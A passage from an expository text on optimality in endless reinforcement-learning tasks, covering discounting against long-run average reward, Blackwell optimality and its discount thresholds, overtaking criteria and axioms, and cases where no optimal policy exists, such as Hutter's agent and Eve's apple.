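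Σ d(s) v(s) = g + γg + γ²g + … = g / (1 − γ).

Averaging a policy's discounted values over the states it visits in the long run gives its average reward divided by 1 − γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so ranking policies by this averaged discounted value is the same as ranking them by long-run average reward, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. The same is true for any weights that depend only on the delay and have a finite sum, not just geometric ones. Hyperbolic weights don't qualify because their sum is infinite.

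Sam's two best policies provide a check on the formula. With γ = 0.8, it predicts 6.25/0.2 = 31.25 for partying when healthy and 6.36/0.2 = 31.8 for always relaxing.

| Policy | Value if healthy | Value if sick | Average over the states it visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| party when healthy, relax when sick | **35.7** | **23.8** | 31.25 |
| always relax | 32.8 | 21.9 | **31.8** |

The formula holds, even though partying when healthy is better whether Sam starts healthy or sick and yet comes out worse in the last column. This happens because the last column weights the two starting states differently in each row. Always relaxing keeps Sam healthy on ten weekends in eleven, against five in eight for the other policy, so its average puts more weight on the healthy state, which is the more valuable place to start.

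### Whether discounting matters in an endless task

An agent that can choose its action separately in each state doesn't need to average over states, because one policy is best from every state. But a robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list in a table, so its program calculates actions or values from a formula with fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Researchers call this *function approximation*. Adjusting a number to improve the agent's behaviour in one state also changes its behaviour in others.

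When an agent can't tell some states apart, there may be no policy that is best everywhere. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan made this point in 1994 in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, the agent has only one real choice, between two actions, and making either action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

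The same problem arises if Sam can't tell whether they are healthy and must either relax every weekend or party every weekend. With γ = 0.7, if Sam starts healthy, partying yields 23.7 and relaxing yields 22.1. If Sam starts sick, partying yields 9.9 and relaxing yields 11.9. Neither policy is better from both starting states, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each state counts.

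Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, compare ways to weight the states. Weighting them by how likely the agent is to start in them overemphasises the beginning of an endless life, since the agent may never see those states again. Arbitrary weights would be extra information that somebody has to supply. They think the natural choice is to weight states by how often the agent visits them. By the identity above, this makes the discounted objective the same as the long-run average, and the discount factor drops out. They conclude, as Sutton and Barto do in their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, that the discount factor is then only a setting of the learning program. They recommend maximising the average directly.

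The calculation is correct, so any disagreement must be about the weights. If every policy is given the same weights, the discount factor matters again. In Sam's table for γ = 0.8, partying when healthy wins whatever those weights are, because it is better in both rows. It loses only when each policy is judged from the states it leads to.

Whether that is fair depends on why the designer was discounting. Suppose Sam's rewards are sums of money, the interest rate corresponds to γ = 0.8, and Sam is healthy today. Partying when healthy is worth 35.7 and always relaxing is worth 32.8. Both figures already account for how often Sam is healthy in later years, at the proper discount. Averaging over the visited states would count this again, as though Sam had also been more likely to start healthy. But if the designer added γ only to keep the total finite, there is no reason to favour the rewards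 near the start, and the weights of Naik and colleagues suit the purpose better than any fixed ones.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", also overstates their result. If a designer weights the starting states, each policy gets a single number, and maximising that number is a valid optimisation problem. They reject it because they think it is the wrong problem for an agent that never stops, which is a judgement about what such an agent is for.

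The choice of γ still matters in an ordinary learning program despite the identity, as Naik and colleagues stress. Common methods such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without averaging over the states that the policy will visit. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that comes several steps later. Suppose that both routes take five steps to return to the start and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. The average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4, but the agent chooses the 1 whenever 2γ⁴ is less than 1, which is true for any γ below about 0.84.

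Dewanto and Gallagher take a more measured position. They derive the same identity, but note that it is only approximate if one weights the values by the starting states or by the states the agent visits early on. In recurrent worlds they favour the average because it needs no discount factor, gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and is closer to how researchers usually score a trained agent, by its undiscounted total over a trial of fixed length. They grant that the theory of discounting works without classifying worlds, that its equations are easier to solve, and that a lower γ makes estimates from limited experience less noisy. They conclude only that maximising the average directly is worth using and investigating further.

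### Learning to maximise the average

The average has its own version of Bellman's equation. If the best average g is the same from every state, it satisfies

h(s) + g = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ],

where h(s) measures how good a start s is compared with other states. Only differences in h matter. For Sam, being healthy is worth 12.73 more than being sick. A healthy Sam who relaxes earns 7 now and has a 5% chance of losing that advantage, and 7 − 0.05 × 12.73 = 6.36, which is g. Partying gives only 10 − 0.3 × 12.73 = 6.18.

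Ordinary value iteration doesn't converge here, because without discounting the values grow forever. The standard remedy, which Dewanto and colleagues trace to White in 1963, is to pick one reference state and subtract its value from all the others in every round. The amount subtracted then approaches the best average. Sam's totals for a fixed number of weekends already show this growth. For a sick Sam, the second, third, fourth and fifth weekends add 4, 5.8, 6.16 and 6.27, approaching 6.36.

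An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn both quantities from experience. Schwartz proposed the first such method in 1993. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state, along with an estimate ĝ of the best average. After each step it moves q(s, a) a little way towards

r + maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − ĝ,

where r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. This is Q-learning with the discount factor removed and the average subtracted. A single ĝ is enough only if the best average is the same everywhere, which is why most of these methods assume a unichain or similar world.

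Researchers usually measure how quickly a learner approaches the best average by its *regret*, the reward that the best average would have given over T steps minus the reward the agent actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Wei and colleagues proved limits on regret for two methods that learn without building a model of the world. One of them requires an *ergodic* world, where every stationary policy keeps visiting every state without a fixed rhythm.

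| Method | Type of world | Regret grows like | Loss per step after a million steps, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITEX (earlier work) | ergodic | T^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | 0.010 |
| MDP-OOMD | ergodic | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |

Methods that build a model had already reached T^(1/2), the best possible rate. In 2019 it was still an open question whether a model-free method could match that rate in every weakly communicating world.

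The constants can be large. The limit for optimistic Q-learning grows with the cube root of the number of combinations of state and action, which is already ten for a small world with 1,000 combinations. It also grows with the largest difference in h between two states, and the designer must know this difference, or an upper bound on it, before starting. These results all apply only to rewards between 0 and 1 and worlds with finitely many states, and they don't cover the robot with a camera.

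Optimistic Q-learning reaches the best average by solving a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/H, where H grows with the planned number of steps, T. A small H distorts the goal and adds about T/H to the regret, while a large H slows learning and adds about √(HT). The two balance when H is the cube root of T, so for a million steps H is about 100 and γ is about 0.99. Here γ is a setting of the program, which is the role Naik and colleagues allow it.

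If the designer knows all the probabilities, linear programming can efficiently find a policy with the best average, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note. They also prove that any finite world has a critical level of γ, below 1, above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum also has the best average. They give a formula for a safe value of γ that requires no assumption about how the states connect. This is less useful for a learner. Naik and colleagues object that the critical level depends on details of the world that the learner doesn't know, and that most methods become unstable as γ approaches 1.

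Dewanto and Gallagher tested average-reward learning on two tasks that end. To keep the average from being 0 for every policy, they added a step that sends the agent back to the start after each attempt. They compared Q-learning for the average with Q-learning for the undiscounted total of a single attempt, using the same trial length and measure of success for both. Both methods reached the same level, but the average-reward method got there faster. This is encouraging for maximising the average, but it provides little evidence about whether to discount, because neither method did.

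Sending the agent back to the start can also change which policy is best. In the earlier example, the agent that reaches its goal in four steps earns 6 per attempt. Going back to the start takes one more step, so its average is 6/5 = 1.2 per step. Now add a more distant goal that takes nine steps to reach and gives 18, for a total of 9 per attempt and an average of 9/10 = 0.9 per step. The distant goal has the higher total but the lower average. The average is the right measure if the agent can start again as soon as it finishes, but an agent that gets only one attempt should maximise the total.

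## Choosing between policies with the same long-run average

Suppose two policies each earn 5 at every step, but one also collects an extra 100 at the start. After n steps, that policy's running average is ahead by 100/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so both policies have a long-run average of 5. Any designer would still prefer the policy with the extra 100. The discounted sums differ by exactly 100 for every discount factor γ, but using them requires the designer to choose γ. Several other criteria distinguish such policies without requiring a particular γ.

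### What discounted value consists of

For a stationary policy in a finite Markov decision process, the discounted value from state s has three parts:

v(γ, s) = g / (1 − γ) + h(s) + e(γ, s).

Here g is the long-run average, h(s) is the bias, and e is a remainder that shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. If the average depends on the starting state, g becomes g(s). Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell.

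The 11-path falls short of its average by 11 at each of its first six steps and never again, so its bias is −66.

| γ | 11 / (1 − γ) | Bias | Remainder | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | −66 | 14.46 | 58.46 |
| 0.99 | 1,100 | −66 | 1.63 | 1,035.63 |
| 0.999 | 11,000 | −66 | 0.16 | 10,934.16 |

When the running total of these excesses and shortfalls never settles, the bias is the total's long-run average. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two loops an agent can follow. One gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other gives 0, 2, 0, 2, …, so both average 1. The running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, … for the first loop and −1, 0, −1, 0, … for the second, so their biases are 0.5 and −0.5.

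Bias separates many of the policies that have the same long-run average. The agent that idles for a million steps before earning 11 per step has a bias of −11 million, while the one that takes the 11-path at once has a bias of −66. When the rewards eventually stop, the bias is the total reward, so maximising it selects the quicker route to the goal and keeps the cleaning robot away from the stairs. If an agent is offered 1 now in exchange for a single penalty of 100 later, accepting gives it a bias of −99, so it refuses, however late the penalty comes.

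### From the average to Blackwell optimality

As γ approaches 1, the term g/(1 − γ) outgrows the other terms, so the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher discounted value. If two policies have the same average, these terms cancel, and the policy with the higher bias eventually has the higher discounted value. If their biases are equal too, their discounted values can differ only in the remainders.

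In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this into a ladder of criteria. A policy with value v\* is *n-discount optimal* if, for every other policy and every starting state,

lim [v\*(γ, s) − v(γ, s)] / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1,

where n can be −1, 0, 1 and so on. Dividing by a higher power of 1 − γ magnifies smaller differences. With n = −1 the criterion is the long-run average, and with n = 0 it is bias optimality. These pairs of streams first come apart at successive values of n:

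| Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in discounted value | First n that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 5, 5, 5, 5, … | 1 / (1 − γ) | −1 |
| 105, 5, 5, 5, … | 5, 5, 5, 5, … | 100 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1 − γ | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … | (1 − γ)² | 2 |

In the third row, both streams total 2, but the first delivers it all at once. In the fourth, the streams also have the same average delay, and few designers would have an opinion about which is better.

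A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Veinott showed that a policy is already Blackwell optimal if it is n-discount optimal for n equal to the number of states.

Each value of n only breaks ties that the earlier ones left, so no bias, however large, can make up for a lower average. If a policy gives up 1,000 units of reward at the start to raise its average by 0.001 per step, all these criteria rank it higher, although it needs a million steps to recover the loss. This is a serious drawback if the machine will be scrapped before then.

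### Why a Blackwell optimal policy exists

Sam's two best policies show why the ranking must settle down as γ approaches 1. Solving the equations for a healthy Sam gives

always relax: (7 − 3.5γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.45γ)]

party when healthy, relax when sick: (10 − 5γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.2γ)].

Setting these equal gives 7(1 − 0.2γ) = 10(1 − 0.45γ), which solves to γ = 30/31. The two values cross only there, so whichever policy has the higher value just above 30/31 also has the higher value for every larger γ below 1.

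Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the general proof, which works the same way. A stationary policy's discounted values solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many.

A finite world has finitely many states and finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise, so the policies' discounted values cross at only finitely many values of γ below 1. If one of these policies is optimal at some γ above the last crossing, it stays optimal for every γ from there up to 1 and is therefore Blackwell optimal, because another policy could overtake it only at a further crossing.

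By the same argument, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. Sam should always party below 5/11, party only when healthy between 5/11 and 30/31, and always relax above 30/31. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this result and extends the idea to agents whose objective accounts for risk as well as expected reward.

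### The Blackwell discount factor

A designer who knew where the last interval began could find a Blackwell optimal policy with any ordinary program for discounted problems. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this point the *Blackwell discount factor*, the lowest level above which the discounted optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. For Sam it is 30/31, and in the three-path example it is 10/11, where the 11-path catches up with the 10-path for good.

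They point out that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often confused it with a lower number, the point from which one particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. Their counterexample has three options, each followed by no further reward:

| Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The first option is Blackwell optimal. The second is better when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, but no option is better than the first when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 3/4 the third option is also worth exactly 1, so a program using that discount factor might return the third option, which is not optimal for γ just above or below 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2.

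Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, even with only two policies, the better one can change any number of times as γ rises. A designer who gets the same policy at γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 can't conclude that it will stay optimal at higher values.

### How close to 1 is close enough

To state their general bound, let k be the number of states, m a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards, and R the largest numerator of any reward, ignoring its sign. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below

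1 − 1 / [2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N], where N = 2k − 1 and L = 2k R m^(2k) 4^k.

The proof uses the fact that the last crossing point is a root of a polynomial that also has 1 as a root. If a polynomial has whole-number coefficients, its degree and the size of its coefficients limit how close together two different roots can be.

For Sam, k = 2, m = 20 and R = 200, so the bound is about 1 − 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that to 1, which makes the bound useless as a setting for Sam's planner. It is still useful in theory, because a program that works with exact fractions can solve the resulting problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the description.

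A much better bound appeared in October 2026. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study games between two players, which include the one-agent problem as a special case. They show that it's enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, and these comparisons involve polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size, and the probabilities have the common denominator M, the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ at the Blackwell discount factor is at least

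1 / (4 W M^(k−1) C),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of k + 1 things, rounding the half down. For Sam this is 1/(4 × 10 × 20 × 3) = 1/2,400, so any γ above 2,400/2,401, or about 0.9996, is safe. The true interest rate at the threshold is 1/30, so the bound is still cautious by a factor of 80, but a designer could actually use it.

In some worlds the threshold is extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of such worlds. One of them, with the signs of the rewards reversed, has ten states. In the first state, the agent can rest for no reward or press a button for a reward of 1. Each press has a one in ten chance of sending it into the first of eight rooms in a row. From each room it has a one in ten chance of moving on, and otherwise it returns to the button. After the last room it enters a final state, where it loses 1 per step forever.

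An agent that keeps pressing will end up there with probability 1, so pressing averages −1 and resting averages 0. But each press has only a one in a billion chance of leading straight through all the rooms, so the agent will press unless γ is above about 1 − 10⁻⁹. At one step per second, that is an effective horizon of about 32 years. For a world of this size, the general bound requires 1 − γ to be about 1,850 times smaller still. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open whether examples exist that close the gap.

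Thresholds are usually easier to guarantee when nothing is random, and when the designer only wants the best average. The three-path example needs 14 states. By their formula, any γ above 0.99995 gives the best average in such a world, though 10/11 would be enough. They also show that when nothing is random, the n needed for Blackwell optimality grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of states, for a given limit on the rewards. Even so, the gap between the Blackwell discount factor and 1 can shrink faster than any inverse power of the number of states.

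All these bounds depend on the denominators of the probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the averages are close enough. If the 11-path gave a reward of 10.001 per step instead of 11, the threshold would rise from 10/11 to about 0.9999.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that should reach correct answers in fewer steps. It notes that a finite set of problems has a single safe discount factor, since one can take the highest of their individual thresholds. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a model might write 500 words and be right 90% of the time, or write 100 words and be right 80% of the time. Counting each word as a step, the longer method is better when 0.9γ⁵⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ above about 0.9997. With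 such a γ, accuracy comes first, and discounting only favours the shorter of two equally accurate methods.

### Differences too small for the computer

Raising γ towards 1 creates a practical problem, because the average makes up a growing share of the discounted value. At γ = 0.999, Sam's values are around 6,360, while the bias of always relaxing is 1.16 for a healthy Sam and −11.57 for a sick one. A learning program therefore has to detect a difference of about 13 between numbers in the thousands. Dewanto and Gallagher add that rounding can erase the last differences, so that a program designed for Blackwell optimality reaches only the best average or the best bias. They recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

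A better method is to remove the average first. Schneckenreither's learning program estimates the average separately, subtracts it from each reward, and then estimates discounted values with two discount factors. The higher factor, 0.999 in the example with two loops, selects the policies with the best bias, and the lower one, 0.8, breaks the remaining ties.

Such ties do occur. Suppose the agent normally follows the loop that gives 2, 0, 2, 0, … and considers going round the other loop once. Its next two rewards would be 0 and 2 instead of 2 and 0, with everything afterwards unchanged, so the total is the same. With γ = 0.999, the program's estimates for staying and for the detour were 0.493 and 0.492. With γ = 0.8, they were 0.555 and 0.145, a difference a learner can easily detect. Schneckenreither reports that the program found the optimal policy in all three problems he tried, including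 controlling admission to a queue. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents a method that also subtracts the average before discounting, for worlds where the average can depend on the starting state.

### Comparing running totals

A designer can also compare two endless reward streams without discounting. Let Dₙ be the first stream's total reward over n steps minus the second's. The first stream *overtakes* the second if Dₙ eventually stays at or above zero. More precisely, the first is at least as good if the lower limit of Dₙ is zero or more. Economists have long used this rule to compare plans for economic growth.

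The policy with the extra 100 overtakes its rival at the first step, and the 11-path pulls ahead of the 10-path for good at the seventeenth. But some pairs of streams keep trading places. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, adapts an example in which an agent chooses between

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

The second option gives a reward of c first and postpones the original stream by one step. If c = 0.5, the running difference Dₙ alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, so neither stream overtakes the other. The same happens for any c between 0 and 2.

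*Average overtaking*, which Veinott introduced in 1966, uses the long-run average of Dₙ instead. The first stream is at least as good as the second if the lower limit of the average of D₁, …, Dₙ is zero or more. In Jonsson's example this average approaches 1 − c, so the agent should take the first stream if c is below 1 and the second if c is above 1. The long-run average reward doesn't distinguish between the streams, because both average 1 however large c is.

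The running difference between 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the first stream is always level or ahead. Under the definition above, it overtakes the second, and the second does not overtake it. Some stricter definitions require a lead that eventually stays above some positive amount, and the first stream fails these because its lead keeps returning to zero. Under average overtaking, the first stream is strictly better either way, because its lead averages one half.

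In a finite Markov decision process, average overtaking optimality, 0-discount optimality and bias optimality all give the same optimal policies. Jonsson calls 0-discount optimality "1-optimality", and Blackwell called it "near optimality". With infinitely many states, an average overtaking optimal policy is still 0-discount optimal, but a 0-discount optimal policy may not be average overtaking optimal.

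### Axioms for an agent that doesn't discount

Jonsson asks what a designer must believe to end up with average overtaking. He starts from five conditions on a ranking of reward streams:

- If one stream is better at some step and worse at none, it is better overall.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop after n steps, for every large enough n, then it is at least as good when both continue for ever.
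- Putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their order.
- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their order.

The long-run average violates the first condition because it ignores an improvement at a single step, and the discounted sum violates the second. Jonsson proves that under any ranking that meets all five conditions, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also average overtaking optimal among them.

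Ordinary overtaking also meets the five conditions but leaves some pairs of streams unranked, so the conditions alone don't imply that the ranking is average overtaking. Jonsson's second theorem adds two requirements. The ranking must compare every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce. It must also be continuous, which means that a stream can't be worse than another if adding any positive amount to its first reward, however small, would make it at least as good. A ranking that also meets these two requirements agrees with average overtaking on all these streams.

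His third theorem gets the same result from only three conditions: the first and last of the original five, and a *compensation principle* that he had proposed with Mark Voorneveld. Under this principle, if a stream has a long-run average, delaying it by one step and filling the gap with a reward equal to that average leaves it exactly as good as before. For the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, …, that reward is 1, which is why c = 1 was the dividing line.

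The principle can also settle other comparisons. Take 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … again. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1, −1, 1, −1, …. The running total of these differences, D, is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Subtracting a copy of D delayed by one step, with a 0 in front, from D also gives 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the order, so comparing the original streams is equivalent to comparing D with its delayed copy. D averages 1/2, so a fair delay would put 1/2 in front. The delayed copy has only 0 there, so it is worse than D. Therefore 0, 1, 0, 1, … is worse than 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

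All three theorems concern streams of expected rewards from stationary policies in finite Markov decision processes. Each stream is the sum of a repeating pattern and a part with a finite total, and the proofs depend on this. Hutter's sequence of ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s doesn't have this form. Jonsson doesn't try to rank every possible stream, since no explicit rule that meets the first two conditions can do so.

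The swapping condition assumes that delay doesn't matter in itself, so the theorems give someone who thinks it does no reason to reject discounting. The condition also conflicts with Blackwell optimality. The streams 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, … differ only by a swap, yet the first has the higher discounted value for every γ below 1, so a Blackwell optimal agent must choose it. A designer who accepts all of Jonsson's conditions would be indifferent between the two streams and would have no reason to require more than the best bias.

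## Whether an optimal policy exists and whether a reactive agent can follow it

The proof that a finite world has a Blackwell optimal policy relies on there being finitely many policies to compare. With infinitely many policies, there may be no best one even if a criterion ranks every pair, just as there is no largest whole number.

Hutter's agent, which gets (k − 1)/k if it collects at step k and 0 if it never collects, has no optimal policy. Total reward ranks all the policies, but collecting one step later always adds 1/(k(k + 1)), so the totals approach 1 without reaching it. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Hutter sums up the result as "Immortal agents are lazy". The example requires infinitely many states, because the reward depends on the step number and the state must therefore include a count that grows forever.

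### A wine, an apple and a button

The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar problem in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. He asked when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves forever, should drink it. If the wine's quality approaches a ceiling, this is Hutter's problem. If the wine is worth its age in years, there is no ceiling for the owner to get close to.

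Waiting can also be painful. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Each time the man comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. If he stopped after k deals, he would spend k more days in Heaven than in Hell, but he accepts every deal and so spends eternity in Hell.

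In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may keep what she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) makes the pieces worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion worth −10. Taking the first k pieces is then worth 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

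The *procrastination paradox* looks similar but has a different cause. Each agent in an endless series, one per step, can press a button, and the outcome is worth 1 if any of them ever does. Pressing at once achieves this, so the problem has many optimal policies. Suppose each agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press or have a proof that a later agent will. If the first agent trusts the second one's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive ways for a self-modifying agent to reason about its future versions can allow this error.

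Yudkowsky (2013) presents a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of formal theories that include ordinary arithmetic, each of which proves that the next is sound. Such theories have only *nonstandard models*, so they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a system, the statement that somebody presses the button at some step can be true even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step. A countdown prevents this error. Each agent gives its successor a counter that is one lower, and the agent that receives 0 cannot rely on a successor to press the button.

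| Problem | Acting or stopping after k | Never acting or stopping | Is there a best policy? | Can the agent get close to the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's reward, collected at step k | (k − 1)/k | 0 | no | yes |
| Wine worth its age in years | k | 0 | no | no ceiling |
| Days in Hell for days in Heaven | k days ahead | Hell forever | no | no ceiling |
| Eve's apple | 1 − 1/2ᵏ | −9 | no | yes |
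| Button | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

### Why distant differences have to fade

A best policy is sure to exist if differences in the distant future matter less and less. More precisely, if two policies act alike for the first T steps, their values must differ by less than some bound that shrinks to zero as T grows. Hutter's example lacks this property, which mathematicians call continuity. "Collect at step 1,001" and "never collect" act alike for 1,000 steps, yet one is worth 0.999 and the other 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", where a sequence of choices approaches a limiting choice worth much less than the values along the way suggest.

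To see why continuity is enough, suppose that the agent has finitely many actions at each step and that nothing is random. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the ceiling. Infinitely many of them share the same first action, infinitely many of those share the same second action, and so on. These shared actions form a new policy, which matches infinitely many policies in the sequence for any given number of steps. By continuity, its value equals the ceiling. For Hutter's agent, the same construction produces "wait forever", which earns nothing.

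Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but one can exist without it. For example, continuity fails in the button problem, but pressing the button now is optimal. Pressing it at step 1,001 is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0.

The discounted sum is continuous when rewards have a limit, because the most that rewards from step T onwards can add shrinks to zero as T grows. Hutter's agent then has a best time to collect. Waiting one more step pays as long as

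γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, or equivalently k < 1/√(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the agent does best to collect at step 4. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are equally good, and with γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 are. Every discount factor has a best step, but that step gets later as γ approaches 1, so the agent has no Blackwell optimal policy.

Discounting may not ensure that an optimal policy exists if rewards grow without limit. If a wine's value equals its age in years and γ = 0.9 per year, it is best drunk in year 9 or 10. But if its value grows by 20% a year, it grows faster than discounting reduces it, so waiting another year is always better than drinking it now.

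Every finite Markov decision process has an average-optimal policy. There are only finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise, so one of them is best, and no other policy does better, even if it uses the past. Continuity can't be used to prove this because the long-run average isn't continuous. Two policies can act alike for a million steps and still average 11 and 0.

### Settling for nearly the best

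If no policy is best but there is a ceiling on the value a policy can reach, the designer can accept a small loss. Hutter's agent loses at most 0.001 by collecting at step 1,000 or later. This works if the agent chooses a step once and keeps to it. If it chooses again at every step and accepts any plan within 0.001 of the ceiling, then from step 1,000 onwards it may keep planning to collect at the next step, as it did with a receding horizon, and never collect. Always choosing the earliest acceptable step avoids this, because at step 1,000 that step is the current one.

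When there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, no option is "nearly the best". Meacham permits any option worth at least 10ⁿ, for some large n. With n = 6, the owner of the wine whose value equals its age in years would wait at least a million years to drink it. Arntzenius and colleagues think that any such threshold is arbitrary, and would only rank the options. For example, someone who asks God for two years of life does better than someone who asks for one.

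Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, gives a more ordinary reason why a best plan may not exist. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery might be better than only delivering to the first, but delivering to the first and then recharging is better than either. The robot can always improve a plan by adding a useful errand. A policy in a Markov decision process avoids this objection because it covers everything the agent will ever do. But Pollock replies that a complicated agent can't construct such a policy, since even 300 yes-or-no facts about the world give about 10⁹⁰ situations. He proposes merging the agent's current plans into one master plan and comparing master plans by expected value. The agent can then keep improving its master plan without ever finding a best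 one.

### Committing to a plan

Eve could decide at the start to take the first million pieces and stop. But after the millionth, she has as much reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others, because taking it is better whatever she does about the rest. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, this one gives her more apple and she still keeps Eden. If she takes infinitely many others, she loses Eden anyway and may as well have the extra piece.

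Arntzenius and colleagues point out that such reasoning never leads to disaster in a choice among finitely many complete plans, because a best plan exists and must include every option that is better whatever the rest of the plan contains. With infinitely many pieces, there is no best plan. If Eve makes all her decisions at once, she has no obligation to take every piece and can choose a large finite number.

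If Eve decides piece by piece, she needs *binding*, the ability to commit herself irrevocably. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she can't bind herself and is sure that none of her choices will influence later ones, it is rational for her to take every piece. They blame her loss on her inability to bind herself. They compare her to an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so the best advice about piece 37 is to take it.

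Meacham rejects this defence. An Eve who can bind herself has more options and therefore faces a different problem, so her success doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. He notes that Eve would stay in Eden with nearly all of the apple if she followed a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces.

A designer who gives a machine a fixed policy makes all its choices in advance, and can choose "take a hundred pieces, then refuse". An agent that recalculates its best action at each step is like the Eve who can't bind herself, so its designer has to provide the commitment, for instance with a counter that the planner can't override.

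The commitment may also have to be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues remark that if Eve has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each piece she means to refuse, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Hutter's agent can tolerate mistakes. If it intends to collect at step 1,000 and each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, it will probably still collect at step 1,000, and almost certainly within a few steps.

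### What the agent has to remember

An optimal policy is of little use to an agent that can't remember what the policy depends on. In a finite, fully observed Markov decision process, the requirements are modest:

| Criterion | What an optimal policy depends on |
|---|---|
| Next state, or a receding horizon | current state |
| Fixed lifetime | current state and steps remaining |
| Discounted sum with constant γ | current state |
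| Discounting with weights that depend on the agent's age | current state and age |
| Long-run average, bias or Blackwell optimality | current state |

Bellman's equation implies that a policy that uses the past can't achieve a higher discounted sum than the best policy that ignores it. The same is true of the long-run average. If a policy that used the past had a higher average than a Blackwell optimal stationary policy, it would also have a higher discounted sum for every γ close enough to 1, which contradicts Blackwell optimality.

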